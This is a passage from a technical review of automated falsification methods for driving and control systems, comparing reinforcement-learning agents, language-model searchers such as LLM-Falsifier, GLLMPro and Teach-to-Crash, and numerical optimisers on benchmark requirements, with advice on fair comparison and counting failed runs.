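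The agent also had little time to learn. Ul Haq and colleagues report about five minutes per simulation, so four hours allow around 48 episodes. The agent chose all its actions at random at first and reduced the random share to 10% over the first 48 minutes.

The rewards made the problem worse by steering MORLOT toward a requirement that was almost impossible to violate. For most requirements, the reward was one divided by the distance to a violation, or a million for an actual violation. MORLOT usually violated the easy requirements first and then tried to cause collisions with fixed objects such as traffic signs. The requirement to avoid these collisions had the third-highest average reward of the five with distance-based rewards, probably because a car passes close to roadside objects even on a normal drive. MORLOT spent the rest of its budget trying to violate it, but no method did so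 on any route in any of the 20 runs.

The reward for making the car arrive late was highest at the start of the route and fell as the car advanced, almost regardless of what the agent did, so the agent couldn't learn from it which actions had helped.

### A neural network in place of the table

Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the state. The network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. They simplified the task to a single requirement, avoiding a collision with the car in front, and again ran each method 20 times per route for four hours.

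DQN found about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, its first collision came about an hour earlier on average, but the difference in efficiency over the whole run was not statistically significant. On the left turn, DQN found significantly fewer collisions than random search. Q-learning with a table still did no better than random search on any route, so removing the unhelpful requirements was not enough, and the table was also a problem.

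In the left turn, DQN learned successfully, but the reward misled it. Over time, it brought the two cars closer together by steering the car in front back towards the car under test, but this rarely led to a crash. The agent received a small reward for closeness at every step and the reward of a million only after a collision. Collisions were so rare that the agent could learn little from that reward, however large it was.

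Random search did well on the left turn because its small changes to the steering of the car in front tended to cancel out. Only four of the 17 actions affected that car's throttle or steering, so it mostly went straight and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend. Its tail then blocked part of the lane, and the car under test ran into it.

DQN's collisions on the other two routes were much the same. The agent learned to steer the car ahead into obstacles on the right, again leaving its rear in the lane. Twice as many collisions may therefore reveal few new defects, although they reliably show that TransFuser has trouble with a partly blocked lane.

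### Designing states, actions and rewards

To make learning easier, Giamattei and colleagues recommend describing vehicles by their positions relative to one another, so that a situation looks the same anywhere on the route. They also suggest using whole manoeuvres, such as lane changes, as actions and letting each one take effect before the agent acts again.

The study by Wu and colleagues has several of these features. Its agent controls two cars and chooses among 12 actions, six manoeuvres for each car. Each episode has five decisions, so there are 248,832 possible sequences. The state includes relative distances and speeds. The agent earns a reward for slowing the progress of the car under test, but this reward is zero if that car doesn't move at all. Without this rule, the agent could earn high rewards by keeping the car stationary, which would make the test useless.

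Wu and colleagues studied how to test requirements that depend on one another. For example, a car may avoid a collision by braking so hard that its passengers are uncomfortable. The researchers compared agents that averaged the rewards for two requirements with agents that kept the rewards separate and varied their weights during training. They ran the comparison on Interfuser, another neural driving system, using ten pairs of requirements and six roads in CARLA.

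Separate and averaged rewards were about equally effective in many cases. Separate rewards tended to produce more violations and consistently gave more varied scenarios, while averaged rewards tended to produce more severe violations. Even with equal weights, a collision counts for more in the average than harsh braking, because a collision earns 10 and the harshest braking earns at most 1.

In a pilot, both types did significantly better than random search, but a team choosing between the methods also has to count training time. In the time it takes to train an agent and run its 100 tests, random search could run 1,300 tests. The agent's tests would have to find failures 13 times as often to match random search's total, though failures found during training would lower that figure.

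### CRLFal and causation rewards

CRLFal, a new entry in the 2026 competition, had much better results with a more informative reward. Khandait and colleagues say it rewards each step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

AT1, the speed limit of 120, shows why this can help. The robustness of an unfinished run depends on the highest speed so far. Once the car reaches 100, the robustness stays at 20 while the car slows to 80 and then accelerates to 95. A score based on the current speed would distinguish slowing down from accelerating, so the agent would learn something from both.

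CRLFal uses two neural networks, an actor that chooses the input values and a critic that estimates the future reward. The actor can set the throttle to any value in its range, whereas a Q-table or DQN chooses from a list of actions. Each run used at most 100 simulations, while the competition allowed 1,500.

The next table compares CRLFal with other methods under the fixed rule. It gives the mean number of simulations in successful runs, with the number of successful runs in brackets where there were fewer than ten. The FReaK figures are from the 2025 competition.

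| Requirement | Random | Part-X | FReaK | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51, first gear | 20.5 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 40.7 |
| AT54, fourth gear | 47.9 | 85.0 | 103.0 | 23.3 |
| AT6b, speed at low engine speed | 472.2 | 307.9 | 17.4 | 53.3 |
| AT1, speed | – (0) | 30.5 | 4.5 | 30.7 |
| CC4, gap between the last two cars | – (0) | – (0) | 1,349.9 | 43.6 (8) |

CRLFal violated AT1 in all ten runs, but Part-X needed about as many simulations and FReaK far fewer. CRLFal's strongest result is on CC4, where ForeSee also succeeded in eight runs but needed 522.8 simulations on average. CRLFal had no advantage on easy requirements. For AT53, which concerns third gear, it needed 13 simulations, while random testing needed 1.5.

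The competition report can make CRLFal look better than it is. The tool ran only under the fixed rule, and the organisers state in their description of it that they copied its results into the table for the free rule. In that table, random testing violated AT51 in one of ten runs, or about once in 14,400 simulations, so CRLFal's figure of 40.7 simulations looks about 350 times better. Under the fixed rule, random testing was twice as fast as CRLFal on AT51. For AT54, CRLFal's apparent advantage of about 190 times shrinks to a factor of two under the fixed rule.

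It is also unclear how much of CRLFal's success came from learning. On CC1, CC2 and CC5, it averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 simulations, while random testing needed between 12 and 37. But its networks train on batches of 64 decisions. If the agent makes one decision for each of the 20 input segments in the five-car model, it needs four simulations to fill a batch, so many runs ended before it could have learned much.

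One possible explanation is that an untrained network produces nearly constant signals because its outputs are similar at every step, and such signals can violate some requirements quickly, as extreme-value tests do. Running the same networks without training would show how much this matters. On CC4 and AT6b, where successful runs took around 50 simulations, learning had more time to affect the search.

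### Reusing a policy on new versions

A team that tests one system repeatedly could spread the effort of training over many campaigns. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* that any update to a driving system can break behaviour that earlier tests had approved, so each new version needs testing again. Ul Haq and colleagues suggested starting MORLOT on a new version with its old Q-tables, but left the experiment to future work. The old tables would not have helped much, because their states almost never recur.

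A better policy might still become less useful as the system improves. If engineers fix TransFuser's trouble with a partly blocked lane, a policy that has learned to block lanes will mostly produce passing tests. It would still be good for checking that the defect hasn't returned, but it would be poor at finding new ones. Before relying on an old policy, a team can test the new version with a few dozen of the policy's episodes and as many random tests, then compare the failure rates.

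### Seeding an evolutionary search with RIGAA

Another way to reduce the cost is to train the agent without the expensive simulator. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, argue that training on full simulations would take too much computation. Their tool, RIGAA, works as follows:

1. Write a cheap reward based on what makes a test difficult, and train an agent on it.
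2. Let the agent generate part of the first population of a genetic algorithm, and fill the rest with random tests.
3. Run the genetic algorithm on the real simulator as usual.

One test problem was to design roads that make a lane-keeping car fail. Each road is a list of straight and curved segments, and it has to stay on the map without crossing itself or turning too sharply. A reinforcement learning agent can learn these constraints without running any driving simulations, and testers can reuse the agent in later campaigns.

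In its developers' tests, RIGAA's test suites were 12.26% more effective than NSGA-II's for the car and 20% more effective for a walking robot in a maze. RIGAA also found 23.6% more failures than AmbieGen and 83.2% more than Frenetic, two other road generators. It ranked second to CRAG in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, which tested lane-keeping systems.

The comparison with NSGA-II shows that better starting tests help, but it doesn't show that they have to come from reinforcement learning. Computing the reward takes little time, so an ordinary genetic algorithm could also search for high-scoring roads and pass them to the main search. The result also depends on the engineer's idea of a difficult road. If the car fails on gentle bends, rewarding sharp ones will steer the first population away from the defect. Keeping some random tests in that population reduces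 this risk.

### When training repays its simulations

The break-even formula for a second simulator also works for training, with numbers of simulations in place of times. If T is the number of training simulations, p the share of random tests that fail, and q the share that fail under the trained policy, training pays for itself once the number of failures found exceeds

T / (1/p − 1/q).

The next table uses the 1,200 training episodes of Wu and colleagues. The first two values of p are close to those of AT2 and AT6b under the free rule, and the third is the upper bound for AT1. The values of q are assumptions.

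| Random tests that fail | Tests that fail after training | Simulations saved per failure | Failures needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 5.7 | 211 |
| 0.4% | 4% | 225 | 6 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 4,500 | 1 |

Training is most likely to go wrong in the last row, even though that row looks the most attractive. There is only about a 21% chance that 1,200 random episodes contain even one such failure, so the agent has to learn almost entirely from rewards for near misses. If getting closer doesn't lead to a crash, as on the left turn, the trained policy may cause failures less often than random tests do, and training then never saves enough episodes to make up for those it used.

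Failures found during training can also count as results if the agent trains on the version that the team wants to test. Even in its first 50 minutes, when it was still exploring, DQN found collisions about as fast as random search. The formula applies mainly when the agent trains on an earlier version, or when the team needs new failures from a finished policy.

Random testing may also be the wrong baseline. If another method needs fewer simulations, its average per failure should replace 1/p. On AT1, Part-X needed about 30 simulations under the fixed rule. Even a policy that found a failure in every test would save only 29 simulations per failure, so it would have to find 42 failures to offset 1,200 training episodes.

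## Language models as the searcher

A large language model has already learned much of what people have written about cars, including that pressing the throttle makes them go faster. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn this by trial and error, while a language model can propose a sensible test before the first simulation, with no training for the task. This prior knowledge helps most when common sense suggests how to cause the failure. On other requirements, language models have sometimes done worse than random testing.

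### The loop of LLM-Falsifier

The approach comes from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced optimisation by prompting (OPRO). OPRO describes a problem in plain language, lists earlier solutions with their scores, and prompts a language model to write better ones. A separate program scores the new solutions and adds the best to the next prompt. On small problems, OPRO sometimes matched or beat hand-designed heuristics.

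Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues adapted the idea to falsification in a tool called LLM-Falsifier:

1. A program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the Simulink file, and the names of the relevant outputs from the specification.
2. It writes a prompt with this information, the specification itself and the results of up to ten earlier tests.
3. The language model replies with one new test, written as a list of numbers.
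4. The simulator runs the test, and a monitor computes the robustness.
5. If the robustness is negative, the search stops. Otherwise the program adds the result to the prompt and returns to step 3.

LLM-Falsifier requests one test per round, rather than several solutions as OPRO does, so each round takes one simulation. It also needs no initial tests. The prompt keeps the ten most recent tests in the order they ran, whatever their scores, so the best test so far can drop out of the prompt in a long search.

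For each earlier test, the prompt includes the inputs, the robustness, and the outputs at the times of the control points. It also includes the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness, and the outputs at that time. The critical time is when the margin is smallest for "always" and largest for "eventually".

When the two are nested, the critical time comes from the inner one. Suppose that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, a signal must be at least zero at some point between one and three seconds later. In the paper's example, the requirement comes closest to failing at 2 seconds, whose window runs from 3 to 5 seconds. The signal is highest in that window at 3 seconds, so that is the critical time. Lowering the signal slightly there reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

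### One round on AT1

Suppose the prompt for AT1 contains one earlier test, the near miss with the throttle at 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0. Its entry gives a robustness of 0.419 and lists the speed at each control point, starting with 0 at 0 seconds and 82.5 at 8.3 seconds. The list omits the speed at the end of the 20-second window because the nearest control points are at 16.7 and 25 seconds. The entry's critical time supplies that speed, which was 119.6 at 20 seconds.

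One can infer from this entry that the throttle began to close just before the window ended. Raising the fourth throttle value to 100 keeps the throttle fully open until 25 seconds. The speed then reaches 120.2 within the window, and the search stops.

The language model rarely needed this feedback on AT1. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the model in the main experiments, proposed a counterexample in the first round of all ten runs. OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning of its GPT-5 models, so the team looked at the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model that also succeeded at once. It began, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

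The same model handled "if … then" correctly. Requirement AT6a limits the car's speed to 35 for the first four seconds if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds. The model reasoned that a violation needs a low engine speed throughout and a car speed above 35 early on. These traces show that a language model can turn a formula into a goal for the search, although gpt-5-mini may have arrived at its answers differently.

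### Results against the 2025 tools

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested 21 requirements under the free rule, with ten runs each. To limit fees, they capped each run at 100 simulations, while the competition tools had 1,500. They ranked the tools by the number of successful runs and then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK, which searches a linear surrogate. On six requirements, it found a counterexample in the first simulation of every run.

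The table shows some of the successes and all the worst results. As before, the number of successful runs is in brackets if it is fewer than ten.

| Requirement | Random | Best 2025 tool | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed | – (0) | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AT6b, speed at low engine speed | 251.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| CCx, gaps between all neighbouring cars | 338.1 (7) | 110.5 | 9.0 |
| CC5, gaps between two pairs of cars | 28.5 | 31.4 | 17.1 |
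| CC4, gap between the last two cars | – (0) | 176.7 | 58.6 (5) |
| NN, levitating magnet | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0 (1) |
| NN with a wider tolerance | not run | 30.9 | – (0) |
| AT51, first gear | 923.0 (1) | 8.7 | – (0) |
| AT54, fourth gear | 932.0 (3) | 2.4 | – (0) |
| SC, steam condenser | not run | 45.1 | – (0) |

LLM-Falsifier beat the best 2025 tool outright on 12 requirements, but on nine of them it saved fewer than five simulations. Running four fewer simulations saves two minutes at 30 seconds per test, or 5.6 hours on the satellite model. The difference of 1.5 simulations on AT6b is also too small to establish with ten runs.

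The result on CCx is much stronger, because LLM-Falsifier needed about a twelfth as many simulations as FReaK. The failure probably depends on timing, judging by ATheNA's hand-written score for CCx, which rewards a high throttle at the start and a low one at 17 seconds.

On NN, LLM-Falsifier found a counterexample in only one of ten runs, whereas 100 random tests would find one in about 93% of runs, based on the rate at which random tests violate NN. LLM-Falsifier might have succeeded in more runs without the cap of 100 simulations. But FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on average for each of the four requirements that LLM-Falsifier never violated.

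Some of these failures have plausible explanations. The scores for the gear requirements have plateaus, so they give a language model or any other searcher little information. For the magnet and the steam condenser, the signal names give few hints about what causes a violation. Most people know how to make a car go fast, but few could say how to move a magnet's target so that a neural network fails to settle the magnet in time.

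### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts of their method matter, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran an ablation study with gpt-5-nano, a smaller model, using little reasoning. They started with a prompt that contained only numbered inputs and the robustness of earlier tests. They then added the signal names and the specification, next the outputs at the control points, and finally the critical time. In the table, each column after "Scores only" also includes the information from all earlier columns.

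| Requirement | Random | Scores only | + names and specification | + outputs | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | – (0) | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| CC3 | 77.9 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AT6c | 185.2 | 61.1 (7) | 13.3 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| AT6b | 251.3 | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| CC5 | 28.5 | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |
| NN | 38.6 | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |

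On AT1, nearly all the gain came from adding the names and the specification, which reduced the average from 25.2 simulations to 1.4 and left the language model almost nothing to search for. The study added both at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

AT6b gives better evidence of searching. The names and the specification identify the goal, which is to drive fast at a low engine speed, but not the right amount of throttle. With that information alone, the model took 50.7 simulations on average and failed in one run. When the prompt also included the car and engine speeds from earlier tests, the average fell to 14.2. The model evidently used these outputs to adjust its next test, which a searcher that receives only a score can't do.

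With scores alone, the small model was not a strong optimiser. Counting failed runs as 100 simulations each, it used about 160 simulations per counterexample on AT6b and 85 on AT6a. Random testing used 251 and 74 respectively, so there is no clear difference over ten runs. On NN, the model found no violations in 1,000 simulations, whereas random testing would be expected to find about 26.

The model with scores alone clearly beat random testing on AT1, CC3 and AT2, where it needed 1.5 simulations instead of 7.6. This is possibly because it tends to propose simple inputs, such as everything at its maximum, which random draws almost never produce. If so, its advantage on these requirements comes from the kind of test it tries first rather than from skilful use of the scores. Comparing it with constant extreme-value tests would show whether this is so. The transmission car has only four such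 tests, and running them in random order finds the AT1 violation after 2.5 simulations on average.

Including names in the prompt can also make the search less reliable. On CC5, the small model succeeded in every run when the prompt contained only scores, but in only five runs when it also contained the names and the specification. The CC5 formula combines "always", "eventually" and "if … then", and the model may have misinterpreted it and repeated the same approach.

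One of the six first-simulation successes needs checking. The requirement NNx concerns how the magnet settles in its first three seconds. gpt-5-nano found a violation with its first simulation in every run, even when the prompt contained neither names nor a specification, while FReaK needed 192.3 simulations on average. An unusually simple input may be enough to violate NNx, but a wrong input range would also explain the result. ARIsTEO had a perfect record on NNx in 2021 because its input range was wrong.

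### GLLMPro in the 2026 competition

GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, used the full-size GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. According to Khandait and colleagues, its prompt contains the requirement, the original signal names, the input ranges and the robustness of earlier tests. They don't mention the outputs of those tests. The language model proposes up to eight tests at a time. A filter discards malformed, out-of-range and repeated tests before they reach the simulator, and these don't count towards the budget of 1,500 simulations.

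GLLMPro ran only under the fixed rule. The next table compares it with random testing and with FReaK's 2025 results under the same rule.

| Requirement | Random | FReaK | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | – (0) | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| PM, pacemaker | 575.8 (6) | not run | 4.8 |
| AT6a | 156.6 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 17.4 | 316.7 (9) |
| AT6a, AT6b and AT6c together | 149.0 | 13.1 | 350.8 |
| AT51 | 20.5 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
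| AT54 | 47.9 | 103.0 | 161.0 |
| NN | 277.2 | 37.2 | 158.2 |
| NN with a wider tolerance | not run | 534.0 | 170.1 |
| CC5 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 250.9 (7) |

Much like LLM-Falsifier, GLLMPro did best where signal names suggest an extreme input. The pacemaker, for example, must deliver at least eight paces in ten seconds, and its input is a lower limit on the heart rate, set between 50 and 90 beats per minute. Fifty paces a minute is just over eight in ten seconds, so the obvious test is to hold the limit at 50 throughout. Half of GLLMPro's runs found a violation within the first one or two simulations.

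A language model can also use such a hint more directly than a numerical optimiser, by immediately writing down the extreme input. ATheNA's hand-written score for AT1 included the same hint, but ATheNA never found the violation.

On AT6b, GLLMPro did no better than random testing. It used about 483 simulations per counterexample, counting its failed run as the full 1,500, while random testing used 472. The missing outputs are a likely reason, since GPT-5 is a stronger model than gpt-5-nano and outputs made the largest difference to AT6b in the ablation. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different input rules.

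CC5 was again a problem. GLLMPro used about 890 simulations per counterexample on it, including the three failed runs, while random testing used 37. GLLMPro also took much longer to violate the three AT6 requirements together than to violate AT6a alone. The combination should be no harder to violate, because any input that violates AT6a also violates the combination. The longer formula seems to have led the model to propose worse inputs.

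Among the requirements without an obvious answer, GLLMPro did best on the magnet with a wider tolerance. It found a violation in all ten runs and needed about a third as many simulations as FReaK. LLM-Falsifier never found one under the free rule, but its runs ended after 100 simulations, and GLLMPro needed 170 on average. A language model can therefore make progress on a problem like this, at least with a larger budget and the simpler signals of the fixed rule.

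### Whether the models had seen the benchmarks

Language models learn from text collected on the internet, which may include the benchmarks themselves, a problem called contamination. The automatic-transmission car benchmark has been public since 2015, and competition reports have been online since 2017. The 2022 paper on ATheNA suggests a score for speed limits that rewards more throttle and less braking. GLLMPro's version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so it could not have learned from the report by Khandait and colleagues, published on 22 December 2025, but the earlier reports were available.

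Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not check for contamination. The models failed to violate AT51, AT54 and NN, which other tools have violated, and this suggests that they did not simply recall known counterexamples. On AT1, however, a model could reach the same answer from memory or by common sense, so success there doesn't show which it used.

Even the prompt with scores alone could let a model recognise the transmission car. It leaves out the names, but it has to give the range of each number so that the model can propose a valid test. Seven numbers from 0 to 100 and three from 0 to 325 could be enough for a model that had read about the car. The small model's 25.2 simulations suggest that it didn't recognise the car, but a larger one might.

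The competition's five synthetic benchmarks, SB1 to SB5, would make a better test. They are neural networks trained to be hard to falsify. Their inputs range from 0 to 1, and their outputs have names such as b1 and b2, so knowledge of cars or magnets can't help. They first appeared in the competition in 2025, which also makes contamination less likely. ForeSee violated three of them in four to six of its ten runs and never violated the other two, so there is room for a better searcher. But Khandait and colleagues list no GLLMPro results for any of the five, and LLM-Falsifier's experiments didn't include them. The published results therefore don't show how well a language model searches when it can't rely on names or memory.

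A team can investigate this on its own system by running the same search with three prompts:

- one with the real signal names
- one with neutral names, such as input 1 and input 2
- one with the names swapped, so that the throttle carries the brake's name and the reverse.

If the model does as well with the neutral names as with the real ones, the gain comes from searching. If it does much worse with the swapped names than with the neutral ones, it is relying on the names and is slow to correct itself when the scores contradict them. The team should also rescale the inputs to run from 0 to 1, so the ranges don't reveal what the system is.

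Most real systems have meaningful signal names, and a searcher should use them. But relying on names limits how far the benchmark results generalize to other systems. Names help a searcher find failures that an expert would think of and may already have tested for. Failures that nobody expects are harder to find from a description, and they are often the reason for running an automated search.

### Larger models and more reasoning

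Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also compared three language models using the full prompt:

| Requirement | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-5-nano, low effort | gpt-5-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| AT53, third gear | 19.0 (9) | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| AT6b | 15.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| F16 | 12.4 (9) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| CCx | – (0) | 20.0 (1) | 9.0 |
| CC4 | – (0) | – (0) | 58.6 (5) |
| CC5 | 8.9 | 29.0 (7) | 17.1 |
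| AT54 | 4.0 (1) | – (0) | – (0) |

The choice of model made little difference on AT1, but on CCx gpt-5-mini succeeded in every run and gpt-5-nano in only one, whichever of the four prompts it received. Gpt-5-mini was the more capable model and also had more reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The open model did best on CC5 and was the only one to violate AT54, which it did once.

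Earlier work had also found that how well optimisation by prompting works depends on the model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemini Pro, and reported that small models are limited as optimisers. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates two causes of failure. A model may fail to identify the structure of the problem, or it may identify the structure but make mistakes during the search.

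This distinction fits the results for falsification. On AT6b, the small model could work out the goal from the formula but needed feedback to find the right throttle. On NN, no version of the prompt led it to a violation, which looks more like a failure to understand the problem. More output data may help in cases like AT6b, but a model that doesn't understand the problem may need a description of how the system works. For example, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest telling the model how engine speed determines the choice of gear.

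The models in these experiments are well behind the best of late 2026. Current models may well succeed on some of the requirements where gpt-5-mini failed, so those failures don't establish a limit of the method. But better reasoning can't extract information from a score that stays the same, so plateaus will remain a problem unless the prompt includes something more informative. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the benchmarks and published results, which makes tests on unfamiliar systems more important.

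### Teach-to-Crash

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to design traffic scenarios meant to cause collisions in the CARLA simulator. The car under test follows a motorway with two other cars around it. Each scenario lasts 60 seconds, divided into six steps. For each step, the scenario gives each of the other two cars a target speed and one of eight positions around the car under test, which makes 24 numbers per test.

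A small model, the Student (gpt-5-nano), writes ten scenarios at a time. A stronger model, the Teacher (gpt-5-mini), gives it a line of advice when progress stalls. Progress means that the collision rate and the time to collision over the last ten tests have each improved or reached their targets of 90% and 12 seconds.

The main comparison was with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that searches the same grid of positions. The team ran each method ten times at each of two speeds for the car under test, about 60 and 48 mph. The first three rows of the table give the reported averages over both speeds, and the last two are calculated from them.

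| | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that end in a collision | 91% | 79% |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 |
| Mean time to a collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s |
| Length of a test, from the first two rows | 24 s | 16 s |
| Length of a test, from the first and third rows | 22 s | 31 s |

A method can cause collisions in a smaller share of its tests and still find more collisions per hour if its tests are shorter. A simulation stops at a collision, so early collisions leave time for more tests. PAFOT's first two figures are consistent with each other if its tests lasted 16 seconds on average, compared with 24 for Teach-to-Crash.

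But PAFOT's other results contradict this explanation. Its collisions took longer, and tests without a collision ran for the full 60 seconds, so its tests should have averaged about 31 seconds. That would give it about 91 collisions per hour, fewer than Teach-to-Crash. At the lower speed, the mean time to a collision was 25.0 seconds. Even if every test had ended in a collision, there could have been at most 144 per hour, but the paper reports 197.

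Ghazal and colleagues suggest that a few PAFOT runs found a way to cause collisions almost instantly. Such runs would also have lowered the mean time to a collision, which barely varied between runs at the lower speed. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measured differently, so it is unclear which method found collisions faster.

The two methods caused collisions in 91% and 79% of tests, so neither had to look for rare failures. At those rates, the first collision takes 1.1 and 1.3 tests on average. The grid positions are all close to the car under test, so random scenarios on the same grid might also cause many collisions, but the study had no random baseline to check this. The study also compared against ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios without learning from the results. ChatScene caused collisions in 64% of its tests, but it doesn't use the grid, so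 this comparison can't show how much the grid contributed.

The Teacher's contribution is also uncertain. The paper reports that at least 77% of all collisions came from tests that followed the Teacher's advice, but those tests also made up at least 77% of all tests. At both speeds, tests without advice had a slightly higher collision rate (92.6% against 90.8% at the higher speed). The advice may still have helped, because the Teacher stepped in when the search was going badly. To measure its effect, the team would have to repeat whole runs with the Teacher switched off. The team also didn't try the stronger model on its own.

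Teach-to-Crash produced about 404 distinct collisions per run, compared with about 246 for PAFOT. The study counts two collisions as distinct if their scenarios differ in any position or 10 mph speed band, even if the difference comes after the crash. The average collision happened after 18 seconds, which typically ended the test during the second of its six steps, so the last four steps had no effect. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of crash the method found.

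The study also estimated how many collisions the car under test could have avoided, since an unavoidable crash reveals no defect in its software. A collision counted as avoidable if, at some point in the two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side or enough distance to stop. Of the collisions from Teach-to-Crash, 40% were avoidable at the higher speed and 80% at the lower speed, compared with 31% at both speeds for PAFOT. This advantage is more useful than a higher collision rate, although the thresholds are the team's own rules of thumb.

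### Combining language models with numerical optimisers

Language models often find a good first test but have trouble adjusting it precisely, while numerical optimisers have the opposite problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues propose combining the two in future work. The simplest version would run a few tests from a language model and, if none fails, pass the results to a numerical optimiser.

In their experiments, gpt-5-mini found a violation in every run on 14 of the 21 requirements, using fewer than ten simulations on average for each. (LLM-Falsifier ranked first on a slightly different set of 14.) A team could therefore start with the language model and switch to FReaK after ten unsuccessful tests. FReaK could fit its first surrogate to those ten tests. On AT51, which the language model never violated, the total would rise from the 8.7 simulations FReaK needs alone to roughly 19. On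 CCx, many runs would finish before the switch and avoid most of the 110 simulations that FReaK needs.

Other search methods can also use a language model's suggestions. A genetic algorithm can include the model's tests in its first population, as RIGAA does with tests from a trained agent. In Bayesian optimisation, a language model could supply the prior for πBO in place of an engineer. The prior's influence shrinks as the search proceeds, so a wrong guess like the one on CC5 would do less lasting damage.

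A hybrid also needs some random tests in its opening round. If the language model generates every early test, the tests may all follow the same idea, leaving the surrogate with no data from the rest of the space. To check whether the language model helps, the team can run the same optimiser but replace the language model's tests with ones that hold inputs constant at extreme values. These take almost no computation to generate and may work just as well.

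## Checking a claim that one searcher beats another

Fair-minded people can rank the same searchers differently using the same simulations, depending on how they count failed runs, set-up and computing time, and on which failures they accept. On CC4, a hard requirement on the gap between the last two cars, the language-model tool LLM-Falsifier ranks behind FReaK by one sensible measure and ahead of it by another.

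### Equal conditions

In a fair comparison, every method searches the same input ranges with the same signal shapes, uses the same failure detector, has the same budget and gets about the same amount of tuning. MORLOT's lead over random search disappeared once both used the same collision sensors. CRLFal's lead on AT54 shrank from a factor of about 190 to two once the input rules matched.

Tuning is the hardest of these to equalise. *Dynasto* (2026), a study of driving tests with two simulated vehicles, gave every method 4,000 tests and the same simulator, possible actions and rules for valid scenarios. The optimisers still had different settings, which the study lists as a threat to its results. In the competition, the FReaK team used a time step of one second for the fuel controller after finding five seconds too coarse, and other teams adjusted their tools for each requirement.

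Reporting the best of several settings also favors lucky results. Suppose a team tries five equally good settings, runs each ten times and reports the best mean. If the results vary as much as those of random testing, that mean will be about a third too low. The team can avoid this by rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds, or by tuning on some requirements and reporting results on others. The total should include training runs like SimFusion's and the simulations used for tuning.

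Every comparison also needs a simple baseline. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) discusses an award-winning paper that used evolutionary search to repair software bugs. Each run could evaluate up to 400 candidate repairs, in ten generations of 40. For half of the bugs, the search needed 41 evaluations or fewer on average, so it typically found a repair in the random first generation, before any evolution. Random search would probably have done about as well, but the repair paper didn't include it.

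Such omissions remain common. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) counts more than 100 baseline methods in the studies it surveys, but lists random generation in only four studies. Constant extreme-value tests should be in the comparison too, because they need no tuning and four of them are enough for AT1.

### Counting failed runs

The competition's mean number of simulations leaves out runs that find no failure, so a tool that stops early can look fast. Suppose one random test in 1,000 exposes a failure, so that random testing needs 1,000 simulations on average to find one. With a cap of 1,500 simulations, it succeeds in about 78% of runs, and those runs take 570 simulations on average. With a cap of 100, it succeeds in 10% of runs, but the mean falls to 50.

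A better measure is the number of simulations a tester should expect to use when restarting the tool after each failed run until one succeeds. Let s be the chance that a run succeeds, A the average number of simulations in a successful run, and C the cap. On average, (1 − s)/s runs fail before the first success, so

expected simulations with restarts = A + C(1 − s)/s.

If k of n runs succeed, k/n is an estimate of s, and the formula becomes

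(kA + (n − k)C) / k.

This is the number of simulations in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. In the example above, the measure is 1,000 with either cap. According to *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018), COCO, a platform for comparing optimisers, uses the same measure under the name average runtime.

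The next table applies it to CC4 under the free rule, with the competition tools' 2025 results.

| Tool | Successful runs | Mean simulations in those runs | Cap | Expected simulations with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Falsifier | 5 of 10 | 58.6 | 100 | 159 |
| FReaK | 10 of 10 | 176.7 | 1,500 | 177 |
| ForeSee | 7 of 10 | 477.4 | 1,500 | 1,120 |
| ATheNA | 1 of 10 | 561.0 | 1,500 | 14,061 |

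The ranking by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues places LLM-Falsifier third on CC4 because it gives priority to the number of successful runs. LLM-Falsifier comes first when searchers are ranked by total simulations per success. The means for ForeSee and ATheNA differ by only 18%, but ATheNA used more than 12 times as many simulations per success.

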